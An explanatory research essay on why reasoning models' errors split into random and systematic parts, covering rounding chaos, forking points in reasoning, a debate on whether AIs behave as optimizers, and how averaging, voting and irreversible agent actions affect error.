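Rounding alone can change the length of a reasoning model's answer by thousands of tokens. Part of the contrast with the other two models comes from the length limit, which was 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. The effect on accuracy is much smaller on MATH-500 than on AIME'24, where 9 points is fewer than three problems. If results on different problems vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.04 points on 500 problems would be expected from a model that departs from its usual result about 6 percent of the time. Although nearly all of the texts diverge, most therefore still lead to the same result.

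Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how such a split develops in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and again always picked the most probable token. At first the texts were identical and the change was visible only in the model's internal states. Then one token differed, that token became part of the model's input, and the two texts quickly diverged. About 90 percent of the pairs followed this pattern. The distance grew in sudden jumps rather than at the steady exponential rate of a textbook chaotic system.

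Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that rounding errors in a model's early layers either grow rapidly or disappear. A change below a threshold that depends on the input leaves the output exactly the same.

In ordinary use, the random draw of tokens makes attempts differ almost immediately, even without rounding errors, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents. For the random share, it matters whether attempts that already differ go on to reach different answers, and whether long attempts do so more often. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues in which longer outputs were less consistent. But a longer text has more places to differ, so this result doesn't establish that its final answer is less consistent.

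An accidental slip can also be amplified more directly, by making later mistakes more likely. Hägele and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues' finding that failed branches of reasoning systematically bias the steps that follow. Sinha and colleagues similarly saw accuracy drop after earlier errors. If a slip happens in only some attempts, its later effects count as random error.

### Chaos and difficulty

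Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, connect chaos to difficulty in a different kind of model, one that doesn't write out a chain of thought. Their models solve Sudoku, mazes, and arithmetic and visual puzzles by passing an internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers kept each puzzle fixed, varied the starting state over a grid, and counted the loops the model needed before its answer stopped changing.

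On harder puzzles, almost identical starting states could need very different numbers of loops. A map of these numbers formed a fractal, a pattern that shows more detail as you zoom in. The slow runs spent a long time near answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze.

This chaos affected how long the models took much more than what they answered. Lai and colleagues excluded cases in which fewer than 90 percent of the starting states reached the model's final solution, so answers could vary little among the remaining runs. Their finding may help explain why attempts at the same question differ so much in length, but it doesn't show that longer attempts have more random error.

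A model can take a chaotic route to its answer and still answer consistently. In one of their experiments, they trained a small model to solve systems of equations and tested it throughout training. Early on, runs from different starting states settled smoothly on different answers, most of them wrong. Once the model learned to solve the problems, its runs began to converge on the correct answer, though they took chaotic routes past the old wrong ones.

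### Branching between plausible answers

Random error could arise at a few points where a model's reasoning could plausibly go in different directions, rather than building up gradually. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such branching in two 8-billion-parameter models. They took one chain of reasoning for each of 100 multiple-choice questions, went back to successive points in it, and had the model write at least 200 new endings from each point.

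The proportion of endings that reached each answer stayed level or drifted slowly over long stretches, then jumped at a few forking points, sometimes at a single token. With fewer endings per point, the proportions seemed to fluctuate everywhere, but these fluctuations shrank with the square root of the number of endings, as sampling noise would. These results count against the idea that every step adds a little randomness to the answer. However, the endings were short, at most 1,536 tokens, and Bigelow and colleagues did not compare long chains with short ones.

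*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that 83 percent of the forking points its method selected on AIME'24 problems came right after or in the middle of a key step, for example halfway through an equation. The most prominent tokens at these points were variables, digits and symbols such as plus and minus signs. Changing a sign in an equation can change the rest of the solution.

Much of a long reasoning chain may have no effect on the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The model with 4 billion parameters changed its answer on only 32 percent of tasks, usually early in the chain. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

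On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded which option the model gave the highest probability. Before any reasoning, this option is the same in every attempt with the same prompt, apart from rounding effects. Ignoring brief flips, they found that it never changed on about half of the questions. Attempts that keep the initial answer agree with each other, so random error must come from attempts that switch. The number of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how many chances an attempt has had to change its answer.

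Branching would make the random share rise with length if questions with long reasoning have more forks. If a model always follows the same line of reasoning on short questions, any error there is systematic. If on long questions it chooses evenly between lines that lead to different options, one of them correct, its random share under the Brier split is 0.5, whether there are two, three or four such options. The first fork therefore raises the share from 0 to 0.5, but further forks of this kind add nothing, so the curve should level off.

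Some evidence suggests that models reason longer when more answers are plausible. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models rated how likely various inferences were. Models tended to reason longer about items on which people's ratings were more spread out, with a rank correlation of up to 0.50. The correlation between reasoning length and the time people took was at most 0.25. Models explicitly considered alternative scenarios in 90 of 100 sampled chains of reasoning. This evidence is indirect because the spread in ratings reflects disagreement between people, not between a model's own attempts.

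Branching fits the available evidence better than steady accumulation does. Researchers could test whether branching explains the trend by applying Bigelow and colleagues' method to long and short attempts at the same question and checking whether the long attempts contain more or larger forks.

### Correction that removes only the drift

The random share could also rise because language models correct their systematic errors but not their random ones. In the accumulation model with b = 0.1 and s = 1, suppose the language model stops the drift after 100 steps. Squared bias then stays at 100 while variance keeps growing, so the random share rises from 0.50 at step 100 to 0.91 at step 1,000. Without the correction, the share would fall to 0.09 by then.

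Other kinds of correction don't have this effect. If the model instead moves a tenth of the way back toward the correct result at every step, it limits both kinds of error, and the random share falls from 0.99 and levels off at about 0.84.

The evidence that models correct themselves selectively is weak. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that spontaneous changes of course during reasoning do not reliably correct a model's errors, even when the model is uncertain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that more reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered the random share of errors in most models tested, whereas a correction that removed only drift would have raised it.

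### The argument about dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues also make a more abstract observation about dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language model is one because each token it writes affects the next. They argue that optimizers, which consistently act to achieve one fixed goal, have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being an optimizer, just as a point picked at random in a square has no chance of lying exactly on a given line. They conclude that nobody should expect an AI to act as an optimizer unless considerable effort goes into making it one. They also expect this to become harder as models become larger and have more possible states and actions.

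RobertM objected to this argument and quoted a rebuttal by the model Claude Opus 4.5. According to the rebuttal, systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all possible systems, yet language models do both. Developers train systems toward useful behavior rather than picking them at random, so that proportion is irrelevant. RobertM added that AI companies are already making the considerable effort in question because they want systems that can solve hard problems over long periods.

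Sohl-Dickstein replied that the rebuttal was correct and that this was his point, since developers have to work hard for almost any interesting property. He argued that companies work to reduce the total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. A model with no training error left would be a perfect optimizer and pursue exactly the goal it was trained on, so the question is how a very capable but imperfect model fails.

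That reply makes the argument reasonable but much weaker. If every useful property takes work, the argument gives no reason to think consistency will be harder to achieve than the right goal. It also doesn't predict whether errors will be random. For example, a system that gives the same wrong answer to every question is not a useful optimizer, but all of its error is systematic. Because the argument doesn't involve length, it can't explain why the random share would be higher in long attempts than in short ones.

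Training may also affect the random share of errors, even unintentionally. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues on self-improvement, in which a model learns to concentrate its probability on its better answers. They describe this as essentially reducing variance, but note that the reasoning models they tested still have a lot of it.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging several independent attempts reduces random error, whatever its cause. Hägele and colleagues demonstrated this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 attempts at each question and formed ten non-overlapping groups of up to 32 attempts. Within each group, they averaged the probabilities that the attempts gave to the answer options. They treated each average as a single answer and measured how much the ten answers differed.

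Variance fell in proportion to one over the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If V is the variance of single attempts and E is the number of attempts in a group, then

random share = (V ÷ E) ÷ (bias² + V ÷ E)

The table shows how this works for a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30.

| Attempts averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
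| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

In this example, averaging can never reduce the total error below 0.10. The pattern follows from arithmetic and would hold for any model whose attempts are independent. The experiment therefore demonstrates what averaging does, but it provides no evidence about why the attempts differ or why longer ones differ more.

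Those results use the Brier split. Under the KL split, bias fell slightly as the groups got larger. Hägele and colleagues attribute this to the small constant they add to every probability, but their averaging method can also lower the bias. The KL bias depends on a geometric average, but they used an ordinary average to combine the attempts. If half of the attempts give the correct one of two options a probability of 0.1 and the other half give it 0.5, the geometric average is 0.25 and the ordinary average is 0.30. The KL bias would then fall from 1.39 for single attempts toward 1.20 for very large groups.

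### When voting makes things worse

A user usually needs one answer rather than averaged probabilities, and the simplest way to get one is to take several attempts and choose the most common answer. This helps if the model is usually right, but if it usually gives the same wrong answer, more attempts make that answer more likely to be chosen. The table shows how often the most common answer is correct when the attempts are independent and there are only two possible answers.

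| Attempts in the vote | Single attempts right 60% of the time | Single attempts right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When the most common answer is wrong, only attempts that depart from it can be right, and voting removes exactly those attempts.

A lower random share after voting doesn't mean that voting has helped. With two possible answers, the Brier ratio equals the accuracy, so it rises when voting makes the model more accurate. In the middle column, it rises from 0.60 to 0.98 as the vote gets larger, and the error almost vanishes. In the right-hand column, it falls from 0.40 to 0.02, by which point the model is wrong almost every time and nearly all of its error is systematic.

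### Actions that an agent can't take back

Averaging is harder for agents because every attempt has to start from the same state. On SWE-bench, researchers can restore the software and run the agent again. But an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Hägele and colleagues point out that real-world actions are often irreversible, so correcting the noise these actions introduce will often be impossible or impractical.

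An agent could still vote before it acts, by proposing an action several times and carrying out the most common proposal. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent chooses between a right and a wrong action at each step, and one mistake ruins the task. If each proposal has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the agent would complete the task in only 0.6 percent of runs without voting, but in more than 99.9 percent with a vote of 11 proposals at every step. But at any step where the agent usually proposes the wrong action, voting makes failure more likely.

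Another option is to run the whole task several times on separate copies of the software and keep the best result. Repairs to a program can't be averaged like probabilities, so this requires a way to recognize the best one, such as a reliable set of tests. It also requires an environment that can be copied, which rules out tasks where the agent deals with real customers or moves real money.
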